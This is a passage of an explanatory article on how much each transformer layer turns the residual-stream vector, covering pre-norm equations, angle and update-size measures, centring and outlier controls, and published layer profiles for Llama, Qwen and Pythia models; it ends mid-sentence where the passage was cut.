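# How much each transformer layer changes the residual stream, and where next-token predictions settle

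## What is the residual stream, and what changes at each layer?

The residual stream is the vector, a long list of numbers, that a transformer language model keeps for each piece of its input text. Each layer adds to that vector, and after the last layer the model uses the result to predict what comes next. Researchers can measure how far each layer turns the vector and what the model would predict if it stopped there. In most of the models they have measured, the direction changes a lot in the first layers, less in the middle and later ones, and often a lot again at the end. This pattern is not a reliable guide to where the model works out the next word, because a small turn can change the prediction and the vector can keep turning after the prediction has settled.

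### From text to a prediction

Suppose a model has received the sentence "Marie Curie grew up in the city of Warsaw" up to the word "of". It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of trained numbers for each vocabulary entry, and a token's row becomes the starting vector at that token's position. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 components and passes through 32 layers.

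Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the attention sublayer as a set of heads that gather information from other positions. At the position of "of", a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, takes the weighted sum of the transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at "of". This is how information about Curie reaches the position where the model has to name a city. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

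After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output weights, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers read from it and write to it, but the stream itself does no computing. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. The paper reports hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier output in this way.

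### The equations of one layer

Modern models normalise the vector before each sublayer reads it, a design that goes by the name of pre-norm. Let $h_0$ be the embedding at some position, $h_l$ the vector there after layer $l$, and $L$ the number of layers. With the index shifted by one, the equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for the Llama and Qwen models are

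$$
\begin{aligned}
a_l &= \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})) \\
\hat{h}_l &= h_{l-1} + a_l \\
m_l &= \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)) \\
h_l &= \hat{h}_l + m_l
\end{aligned}
$$

The attention sublayer also takes in the normalised vectors of all earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. The update of layer $l$ is what the layer adds in total:

$$u_l = h_l - h_{l-1} = a_l + m_l$$

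Some models, including the Pythia family, run the two sublayers in parallel on the same input instead of one after the other. The update is still the sum of their outputs.

Since $h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l$ at every layer, one can substitute backwards from the last layer to the first and get

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l$$

The final vector $h_L$ is the embedding plus the sum of all updates. For Llama 3 8B, this sum has 65 terms: one embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. The logits are $z = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U$, where $W_U$ holds the output weights, and the probability of token $v$ is $e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$.

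In a pre-norm model, each sublayer normalises its own copy of the input and the stream itself is never normalised, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) stresses. The stream therefore remains a plain sum. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) discusses pre-norm alongside post-norm, which normalises the stream after every addition, and peri-norm, which normalises each sublayer's input and output. Peri-norm also keeps the plain sum, but post-norm does not, because each normalisation rescales everything already in the stream.

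### Why direction matters more than length

The usual normalisation in current models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its components and then multiplies each component by a trained constant $\gamma_i$:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of components. If $x$ doubles in length, the numerator and denominator both double, so the output stays the same. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the trained constants are applied. Every sublayer and the output weights therefore receive the stream's direction but not its length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero.

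The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the components first. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that LayerNorm removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), then rescales the rest to length $\sqrt{d}$. The trained constants that follow cannot restore what this operation removes. When they ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven open models, the vectors had on average almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1) even before normalisation, so the two normalisations have nearly the same effect on direction.

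Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) give this reason for tracking the angle between a vector before and after a layer in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. Length still matters, because it determines how far the next update can turn the stream. Adding (4, −3) to the vector (3, 4) turns it by 45 degrees, while adding the same update to (6, 8), which points the same way but is twice as long, turns it by about 27 degrees.

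### Additive, but not linear

A sum of 65 terms invites the thought that one could take a term out and see what the model does without it. But the terms depend on each other. If someone deletes the update of layer $k$, every later layer reads a different vector and produces a different update $u'_l$ in place of $u_l$. The final vector becomes

$$h_L - u_k + \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} (u'_l - u_l)$$

and nothing in the additive form says how large the last term is. Csordás and colleagues measured its ingredients directly. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, on school mathematics problems, and compared each later update with the one the intact model had produced. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model altered the later updates much more than skipping one in the second half.

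Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from the stream's additive form. Elhage and colleagues called its structure "deeply linear" because layers read from it and write to it by matrix multiplication, but they were studying models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they set normalisation aside. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University site, objects that the final vector is linear only in the sublayer outputs, which is true of any network. In a network without residual connections, for example, the last output has weight one and all the others have weight zero. A change to the stream at one layer passes through non-linear MLPs, normalisations and attention in later layers, so its effect on the final vector may not resemble the original change.

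The objection seems right, and it also applies to the common practice of splitting the logits into one contribution per sublayer, as *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) does. The split is exact if the scale of the final normalisation is held constant, but that scale depends on the whole vector and changes when any term does. The split describes how the contributions add up to the logits in a completed run. Learning what would have happened without a layer requires removing it and running the model again.

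### Which models the evidence covers

The equations above describe a dense transformer, which applies all of its weights to every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a routing step that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent example, has 43 layers and 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for a given token, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). Routing alone doesn't change the additive equations, because the chosen experts together still produce one vector that the layer adds to the stream.

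The DeepSeek model differs from them for another reason. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream several times wider than any layer's input. It acts as a set of parallel streams (four in the Flash version), which matrices mix from one layer to the next. The streams after a layer are therefore not just the streams before it plus the layer's output. A result about the angle between a single vector before and after a layer must be redefined for several streams before anyone can test it on this model.

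All these measurements require access to a model's internal vectors. Closed models return only text and perhaps a few token probabilities, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them dense. The largest dense model central to this evidence is the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Csordás and colleagues examined. The largest of the seven models that Gupta and colleagues studied has 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot check whether the largest closed systems show the same pattern.

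### Two jobs for one vector

In the example sentence, the vector at "Curie" is used to predict the next token, "grew". Several tokens later, attention at "of" reads information from the position of "Curie" about whose city the model should name. Every position both predicts its own next token and supplies information to later positions. Training improves both, because corrections for the error at "of" pass back through attention to the computation at "Curie".

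Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked whether models do extra work at one position solely to help at later ones (pre-caching), or whether the features most useful for the current prediction also happen to be useful later (breadcrumbs). They trained models while preventing the error at each position from adjusting the computation at earlier positions. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, these models did little or no better than one that always outputs zero. On ordinary text, a model of GPT-2's size performed only slightly worse with this restriction, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but the gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports breadcrumbs, reporting that in Google's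 Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens further ahead than features that served the immediate prediction.

The two jobs seem to interfere with each other slightly in small models. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, inserted an extra slot after each token so that one vector could carry information forward and another could make the prediction. At every size from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the separated model predicted held-out text better than a standard one, lowering the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token) by 0.04 to 0.07. Part of this gain came from the extra computation, since the advantage fell to about 0.02 against a control that had the same extra step but kept the two jobs together.

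The jobs also happen at different depths, at least in the four open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. They asked for the capital of Italy and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when they made it in the top third, because the later position had already received the information it needed. In another test they froze the vectors of all earlier tokens halfway up, and the models still named capitals about as well as before. This doesn't hold for every task. On a reading-comprehension test, one of the models, Mistral-7B, regained its normal score only when the freeze came after layer 30 of 32.

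The vector at each position can contribute both to the prediction of the next token and to later predictions, which makes it harder to tell where a token gets resolved. An update at "city" may do nothing for the prediction of "of" and still matter to the prediction of "Warsaw". The vector at a single position is also an incomplete record of the model's progress. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that in a pre-norm transformer, the vectors at one layer determine the output, but only when all positions are taken together. Curie's birthplace may already be encoded at the position of "Curie" but not in the vector at "of".

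### Three meanings of "resolved"

After "Marie Curie grew up in the city", the next token is easy to predict because grammar almost requires "of", but the token after that, "Warsaw", is hard because the model has to recall a fact. The claim that the model resolves "of" at an early layer and "Warsaw" at a late one could mean three different things.

To find where a prediction settles, researchers read intermediate vectors through a lens, a method that turns each vector into a next-token distribution, and look for the point after which the top token no longer changes. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that function words such as "of" emerge in early layers, and content words and recalled facts emerge in later ones.

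Or it could mean that the vector has settled, so its direction barely changes in the remaining layers. Liu and colleagues point out that if each layer built more abstract features on top of the last, some vectors should stop changing early while others kept changing, depending on how complex the input was.

The residual vector can keep changing after the prediction settles because the output weights map many different vectors to the same top token. The top token depends only on the direction of the final vector, and the directions that give "Warsaw" the highest logit form a region. A vector deep inside that region can turn through a wide angle without changing the top token, while one near the border with "Paris" needs only a slight turn to change it. Even when the top token stays the same, its probability may still rise from 30 to 90 percent, which matters when sampling from the model.

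The remaining meaning is that the later layers no longer matter, so the model could skip them and produce its output immediately, which is called early exit. Only an intervention can establish this, because the claim is about what the model would do without those layers. The answer also depends on which output is being considered. Skipping the upper layers at "city" might leave the prediction of "of" unchanged but remove information that the next position would have used to predict "Warsaw".

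## How is the change at one layer measured?

Judging whether a residual-stream vector has settled requires measuring how much each layer changes it. Researchers use four measures, all computed from $h_{l-1}$, the vector that enters layer $l$ at a given token position, and $u_l$, the update that the layer adds to it.

### The four measures

The cosine similarity of the vector before and after the layer compares the two directions and ignores the lengths:

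$$\cos\theta_l = \frac{h_{l-1}\cdot h_l}{\lVert h_{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

The cosine between the residual vectors before and after a layer is 1 if the layer leaves the direction unchanged, 0 if the new vector is at right angles to the old one, and −1 if the layer reverses the direction. The angular change $\theta_l$ is the angle with this cosine. It holds the same information but is easier to read when changes are small, because the cosine barely drops at first. A turn of 5.7 degrees has a cosine of 0.995, and a turn of 16.7 degrees, almost three times as wide, still has a cosine of 0.958.

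The relative update size, $r_l = \lVert u_l\rVert / \lVert h_{l-1}\rVert$, measures how large the layer's addition is compared with what was already there, ignoring direction. The fourth measure, $c_l = \cos(u_l, h_{l-1})$, depends only on the update's direction relative to the existing vector. It shows whether the update points along that vector, against it or perpendicular to it.

Csordás and colleagues measured $r$ and $c$ in Llama and Qwen models, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also applied them to Phi, GPT-2 and Pythia models. Both measures also work for a single sublayer when its output is compared with the vector it is added to. That vector is $h_{l-1}$ for attention. For an MLP that runs after attention, it is $\hat{h}_l$, which already includes the attention output.

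The angle follows from $r$ and $c$. Dropping the layer index, and writing $h$ for the vector before the layer, the definition of $c$ gives $h\cdot u = rc\,\lVert h\rVert^2$. Therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
h\cdot(h+u) &= \lVert h\rVert^2\,(1+rc) \\
\lVert h+u\rVert^2 &= \lVert h\rVert^2\,(1+2rc+r^2)
\end{aligned}
$$

and dividing the first line by the product of the two lengths yields

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

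An update of length 3 at right angles to a vector of length 10 has $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0$, so it turns the vector by 16.7 degrees. The same update turns a vector of length 30 by only 5.7 degrees. If the update points in the same direction as the vector, then $c = 1$, the fraction becomes $(1+r)/(1+r) = 1$, and the vector doesn't turn, however long the update is.

| $r$ | $c$ | Angular change | New length ÷ old length |
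|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.7° | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 16.7° | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 12.7° | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 17.0° | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0° | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0° | 0.70 |

The formula also implies that an update shorter than the vector can turn it by at most $\arcsin r$, which happens when $c = -r$. With $r = 0.1$, the cosine between neighbouring layers therefore cannot fall below 0.995, whatever the update's direction. Csordás and colleagues found cosines close to 1 between many neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B and attributed them to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to lie in a narrow range of directions. Small updates can produce such cosines even without anisotropy. They are right, however, that $c$ shows differences between layers that the neighbouring cosines do not show.

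### Writing, erasing and strengthening

Csordás and colleagues interpret $c$ in terms of features, which are directions in the stream that represent pieces of information, such as "this is a city". If features are at right angles to each other, an update with $c$ near 0 writes a new feature, one with negative $c$ erases something already present, and one with positive $c$ strengthens it. Chance rarely produces a sizeable $c$, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95 percent of the time.

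They state two limits to this reading. First, models probably store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the features cannot all be at right angles and the reading may not apply to real models. Second, one update can do several things at once. If a layer adds (−3, 3) to the vector (10, 0), it erases part of the first feature and writes an equal amount of a second, but $c$ is −0.71, which would be read as only erasing.

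A value near zero can also be misleading. Adding (3, −3) to (10, 10) strengthens one feature and weakens another, but $c$ is exactly 0 because the two effects cancel in the dot product. The layer appears to be writing something new, although it has only shifted the balance between two existing features. It seems safest to treat $c$ as a geometric measurement and to look for the features by other means.

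### Parallel and perpendicular parts

Any update splits in exactly one way into a part parallel to the vector and a part perpendicular to it:

$$u = \alpha h + u_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2} = rc$$

After the layer, the vector is $(1+\alpha)h + u_\perp$. The parallel part stretches or shrinks the old vector, and the perpendicular part does the turning. As long as $\alpha$ is greater than −1,

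$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert u_\perp\rVert}{(1+\alpha)\lVert h\rVert}$$

The parallel part still affects the angle indirectly, by lengthening or shortening the vector that the perpendicular part turns. The rows with $c = 0.5$ and $c = -0.5$ in the table have perpendicular parts of equal length, but the vector turns by 12.7 degrees in the first and 17.0 degrees in the second.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, tested whether models need the parallel part. They multiplied one part of the attention or MLP output by a chosen factor in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B at once, and left the other part unchanged. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points for attention and by millions for the MLPs, and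 even slight rescaling raised it steeply. Changing the parallel part raised perplexity much less. The MLPs were more sensitive than attention, and perplexity rose quickly once the factor on their parallel part went below 0 or above 1.

The same contrast appeared in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on web text. Removing the parallel part of the MLP outputs raised the loss by 0.12, which corresponds to about 12 percent higher perplexity. Removing the perpendicular part raised it by 16, which is more than the total loss of about 12 for a model that gives every token in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability.

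However, removing each part completely is an unequal comparison. In Qwen3-0.6B, the perpendicular part has, on average, 95 percent of the length of the full attention update, so deleting it removes almost everything that attention adds. The steep rise after slight rescaling is better evidence that the perpendicular part matters more, because that edit is small.

He and colleagues also made the split inside the attention sublayer, comparing the weighted sum that attention computes with the token's own value vector, which is the transformed vector that attention reads from the token's position. Removing the part of the sum parallel to that vector lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by 8 to 10 points, because it also deleted the token's contribution to itself. When they kept that contribution and removed only the parallel part that came from other positions, scores fell by 1.5 points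 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.1 points in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

Removing this cross-token parallel part lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 79 to 62 percent on the paper's retrieval and reasoning tasks with 12,000 tokens of context, so the paper's description of the part as redundant is too strong. This version of the experiment also provides little information about angular change, because its reference is the value vector, not the residual stream.

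Models can learn to do without the parallel part of the attention output if they are trained without it from the start. When He and colleagues trained models this way, the versions with 1.4 and 2.7 billion parameters scored 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than standard ones on six benchmarks. Together with the edits to trained models, this result makes the angle a reasonable summary of what a layer does to the stream, though an incomplete one, because removing the parallel part from a trained model does cause some loss of accuracy.

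### A mean shared by all tokens

The vectors at one layer often share a large component across tokens, so the cosine between a layer's input and output can stay high even if the layer replaces everything specific to the token. Suppose the shared mean has length 10 and a token's own contribution has length 3, at right angles to the mean. If a layer replaces that contribution with another of the same length, perpendicular to both the old one and the mean, the cosine between the two full vectors is still 100/109, or 0.92, an angle of only 23 degrees.

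The remedy is to average the vectors over many tokens at each layer and subtract that average before computing the cosine. This average is different from the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. In the example, the cosine then drops to 0. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends this step in a post on how early layers process nearby tokens. Their cosines compare the same layer with and without earlier context, but the same problem affects comparisons between neighbouring layers. They also suggest interpreting the cosine by squaring it. If a vector held 100 independent pieces of information of equal size, a cosine of 0.9 would mean that about 81 were shared.

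Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, centred their vectors in this way when they compared neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens. They wanted to control for the growth of vector length with depth, but cosine similarity already ignores length. The better reason for centring is that the vectors share a mean. They read a similarity of 1 as meaning that the information is unchanged. A low similarity does not imply that information was lost, because a layer that rotated every token's vector in the same way would produce large angles without losing any.

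Centring also changes what the angle measures. In a model with RMSNorm, the next sublayer receives the vector with the shared mean still in it, so the uncentred angle describes the change in that sublayer's input. The centred angle describes the change in what distinguishes each token from the others. Both angles are worth reporting, as are both the centred and uncentred values of $c$. If a layer shrinks the shared mean, the uncentred $c$ can be negative at every position even though the layer has erased nothing specific to any token.

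### A few very large dimensions

In many models, a few of the vector's thousands of components are far larger than the rest, and they can dominate a cosine in the same way as a shared mean. If one component is 50 before and after a layer, and the others together have length 20 and turn to an orthogonal direction, the cosine is still 0.86. Recomputing the angles without the largest components tests for this effect.

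The closest published control removes directions instead of single components. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) removed the one or three directions along which each layer's vectors varied most, known as the leading principal components. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is unaffected by rotations, instead of the angle between two vectors. They averaged the vectors of each of 10,000 text passages and tested whether passages that were alike at one layer were also alike at another.

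Effective depth condenses the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, which can be compared with the value that equally large, unrelated updates would give. Fifteen of sixteen models fell below that value, so their layers were more alike than unrelated updates would make them. With the leading component removed, all sixteen fell below it. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on one dominant direction, but an angle measured at a particular layer may not be equally robust.

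### First-position tokens

The first token of a text can badly distort an average. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the length of the first-position vector peaks at 310 times the usual value after layer 2, so it dominates an average over the passage. The model's effective depth was 24 percent below the reference by default and 41 percent below when they used only the second position. Using only that position both drops the first token and replaces an average with a single position, so the first token may not explain the whole difference.

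Gemma 3 12B's effective depth was 17.6 percent above the reference by default, but 27 to 42 percent below it under the controls. Rescaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging was enough to reverse the result.

Angles computed token by token are less vulnerable, because length cancels out and the first token counts as only one among hundreds. Liu and colleagues ran 2 million tokens through Pythia-410m, and the vectors of about 0.4 percent of them nearly stopped changing direction in the middle layers. The ones they inspected were first tokens. But the sample came from 4,800 documents, so first tokens made up only about 0.24 percent of it, and some other tokens must behave the same way. Google DeepMind's team notes that early full stops and line breaks sometimes have very long vectors too.

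It is therefore best to analyse the first position, and any other position with an abnormally long vector, separately. These positions have to be excluded before centring because they can distort the mean. If one token in 400 has a vector 310 times as long as the others, it alone shifts the mean by about three quarters of an ordinary vector's length.

### Averages that hide differences

An average angle of 20 degrees could mean that every token turns by 20 degrees, or that most hardly turn and a few turn a lot. To distinguish such cases, Liu and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each token and sorted the curves into clusters. Google DeepMind's team found that the median similarity was moderate but the distribution had a long tail of low values. Even after the first layer, punctuation and common words depended on distant context much more than fragments of longer words did. Percentiles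 and separate curves for different kinds of token show such differences.

Averaging the angles also gives a different result from averaging their cosines and converting back to an angle. If the residual stream turns by 0 degrees at one token and 60 at another, the average angle is 30 degrees, but the average cosine is 0.75, which corresponds to 41 degrees. For the same reason, putting the average $r$ and the average $c$ into the formula does not generally give the average angle. An average $c$ of zero can also result from strongly positive values at some tokens and strongly negative ones at others.

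The choice of text also affects the measurements. Csordás and colleagues got most of their results from ten school mathematics problems, whereas Liu and colleagues used ordinary web pages. A difference between their curves could therefore come from the text rather than the models.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose that 40 layers each add an update with $r = 0.1$, and that every update is at right angles to the starting vector and to all the other updates. Each layer turns the vector by 5.7 degrees, which looks negligible. The cosine between the first and last vectors is the product of the 40 individual cosines:

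$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.01}}\right)^{40} \approx 0.82$$

This corresponds to a total turn of about 35 degrees. The 40 angles add up to 228 degrees, so their sum doesn't measure the total turn either. The total turn would be 76 degrees if all 40 updates were instead the same vector, at right angles to the starting vector and a tenth as long, and zero if each update cancelled the one before.

The total change depends on how the updates relate to each other, which the angles between neighbouring layers don't show. Liu and colleagues also recorded the angle between each vector and the final one, and the angle between successive updates, both of which help to show this. Gahtan and colleagues compared layers at every distance from each other. In many deep models the results matched those from comparing only neighbours, but in the six-layer Pythia-70M, comparing only neighbours missed a decline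 in similarity over longer distances.

### The ends of the model

Curves from different papers do not always start and end at the same place. Lawson and colleagues left out the embedding, so their curves lack the first layer's turn, which the curves of Liu and colleagues include.

The change measured at the last layer also depends on whether the last vector is taken before or after the final normalisation. The trained constants in that normalisation stretch some components more than others, which changes the vector's direction. Taking the vector after the normalisation wrongly attributes this change to the last layer. Lawson and colleagues took the vector before the normalisation, and Liu and colleagues define theirs the same way.

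### Measuring one model

1. Run the model on a few thousand documents of the kind that matters for the question. Save the embedding, the output of every sublayer and the vector after each layer, taking the last one before the final normalisation.
2. Check that the sublayer outputs add up to the difference between successive vectors. If they don't at the last layer, the saved vector has probably gone through the final normalisation.
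3. Set aside padding, the first position and positions with vectors several times longer than the median at that layer.
4. Compute $r$, $c$ and the angle for every remaining token at every layer. Use at least 32-bit precision, because near a cosine of 1 an error of 0.001 can look like a turn of 2.6 degrees. Limit the cosine to the range from −1 to 1 before converting it, since rounding can push it outside.
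5. Plot medians and percentiles, with separate curves for punctuation, common words and word fragments.
6. Repeat the calculation with the mean over tokens subtracted at each layer, and again without the largest components.
7. Add the angle from each vector to the embedding and to the final vector, and the angle between successive updates.
8. Measure an untrained copy of the same model for comparison. Gahtan and colleagues found that effective depth, as a fraction of the number of layers, differed by at most 0.018 between trained models and copies with random weights, so high similarity between layers is not in itself a product of training.

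## How does the change vary from the first layer to the last?

In most of the dense models researchers have measured, the first layer turns the residual-stream vector by a large angle, the following layers turn it by much smaller angles, and the last layer or last few layers change it a lot again. The published results differ mainly in the middle layers, where the amount of change stays nearly constant in some models, declines gradually in others, and drops sharply about halfway through the Llama models.

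Some of this disagreement comes from differences in method. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, examined one Llama model sublayer by sublayer, while Liu and colleagues measured whole layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the measures of Csordás and colleagues to the Qwen 2.5 family. The table gives the set-up for each main profile.

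| Source | Models | Text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B), Qwen 3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 10 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | $r$ and $c$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia, Qwen 2.5, OPT | 4,800 web documents, about 2 million tokens | Angle, not centred |
| Lawson and colleagues | Pythia (70M to 1.4B) | 10 million tokens | Cosine, centred |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages | Cosine and distance moved, per sublayer |
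| Hu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 32B) | Mathematics and common-sense questions | $c$ |
| *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Llama | 900 short puzzles about family relations | $r$ and $c$ |

### Large turns at both ends

In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers each turn the vector by close to 90 degrees on average. The 22 layers between them each turn it by a similar, much smaller angle, and the paper uses 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) as a representative value. The vector's length also changes a lot at the first and last layers and little in between. The Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar pattern.

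An update at right angles to the vector must be about half as long as the vector to turn it by 26 degrees, and 5.7 times as long to turn it by 80 degrees. After the first layer, the embedding makes up only a small part of the vector.

The right angle at the last layer is less certain. Liu and colleagues' script uses the list of vectors that the Hugging Face library returns, and the library's standard Pythia code applies the final normalisation to the last entry. Some of the measured turn may therefore come from the normalisation rather than the last layer.

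Other measurements avoid this problem and still show a large change in the last layers. Csordás and colleagues compared the sublayers' outputs with the stream, a comparison that the final normalisation cannot affect, and found that $r$ rises again in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison and reports a sharp change of direction at the final layer in every model it examines.

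OPT, an older family of models from Meta, is an exception because its last layer does not turn the vector by a large angle on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that OPT's last few layers together perform an operation that Pythia's last layer performs alone.

### Small turns still add up

A turn of 26 degrees is smaller than the turns at the first and last layers, but it is still substantial. If each of the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410m turned the vector by 26 degrees in a new direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, the total turn would be 84 degrees. The real total may differ, but Liu and colleagues found that successive updates point in largely unrelated directions, so a large total is plausible.

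*Write Back the Δ* (2026) compares the vectors at every pair of depths, using 1,000 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. Vectors at neighbouring layers are very similar, but the changes accumulate across layers. The accumulated change seems to carry useful information, since feeding the difference between a later and an earlier vector back into the model improved its predictions more than feeding back the whole later vector.

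A high cosine between neighbours is therefore weak evidence that a layer does little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls layers "idle" when their vectors are very similar to those of their neighbours, such as layers 23 to 28 in one example, where the cosines are above 0.95. But a cosine of 0.95 still allows a turn of 18 degrees per layer, and six such turns in new directions would add up to 43 degrees.

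### The drop halfway up the Llama models

Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the relative update size stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and stays low until it rises in the last few layers. The drop is especially large for attention. The 8B and 405B versions show the same drop, but all three results come from mathematics problems.

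The direction of the updates changes at the same depth. In the first layer, $c$ is close to zero, so the update is nearly perpendicular to the vector. $c$ is then mostly positive for a few layers and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle, it becomes positive again, so the updates lengthen the vector along its existing direction.

The smaller updates account for nearly all of the fall in the angle, while the change of sign mainly affects length. For example, with made-up values of $r = 0.3$ and $c = -0.2$, a layer turns the vector by 17.4 degrees and shortens it by about 1.5 percent. Halving $r$ to 0.15 reduces the turn to 8.6 degrees. Also changing $c$ to +0.2 reduces the turn only slightly further, to 8.1 degrees, but the layer now lengthens the vector by 4 percent. Forty such layers in a row would make the vector almost five times as long.

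Hu and colleagues found the same sequence of positive, negative and positive values in Qwen 2.5, but the final change of sign comes later. They averaged $c$ over layers and sublayers and recorded where the average turned positive. On GSM8K, this happened between 61 and 75 percent of the way through the model in eleven of the twelve versions they tested, which included base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at 43 percent. Most of the transitions are therefore closer to two-thirds of the way through, although Hu and colleagues describe the transition as near the middle.

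The exact position also depends on the text. In the instruction-tuned model with 14 billion parameters, the sign changed at layer 27 on common-sense questions and at layer 32 on GSM8K.

### How the vector can move further and turn less

Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the residual stream vector before every attention sublayer and every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 64 points across 32 layers. They computed the cosine similarity and the distance between consecutive points, where the distance is the length of the sublayer's output. The cosine similarity rose with depth, so later sublayers turned the vector less. But the distance, roughly constant in the early layers, also grew with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. MLPs moved the vector further and turned it more than attention did.

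These results are compatible because the vector gets longer. If an early sublayer adds a perpendicular update of length 2 to a vector of length 5, the vector turns by 22 degrees. If a late sublayer adds a perpendicular update of length 6 to a vector of length 40, the vector moves three times as far but turns by only 8.5 degrees. For perpendicular updates, the angle falls whenever the vector's length grows by a larger factor than the update's length.

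In Llama, the residual stream seems to grow with depth, and to grow faster than the sublayer outputs. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the components of the residual stream vector grow with depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that in the 70B model the stream grows rapidly while the sublayer outputs grow more slowly.

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the growing distance as acceleration. That is accurate for the raw vectors, but the normalised input to the sublayers changes less and less from one sublayer to the next.

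The last of the 64 points in their profile is the input to the final MLP, so the profile omits that MLP's effect and therefore part of any large turn at the last layer. They also measured only the last token of each passage, and the passages were 100 to 500 characters long.

The gradual rise they report looks different from the sudden drop Csordás and colleagues found in the same model. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. A sudden fall in the angle from 17.4 to 8.1 degrees would raise the cosine only from 0.95 to 0.99, which is easy to miss on a curve already close to 1. The texts were also different, and Csordás and colleagues averaged over many positions. Computing both measures on the same tokens would show whether the gradual rise contains a step.

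### Deeper models make smaller turns

So far the comparison has been between layers of one model. Models of different depths also differ from each other. Liu and colleagues averaged the angle over all tokens and all middle layers of each Pythia model, leaving out the first and last layers, and found that this average falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers:

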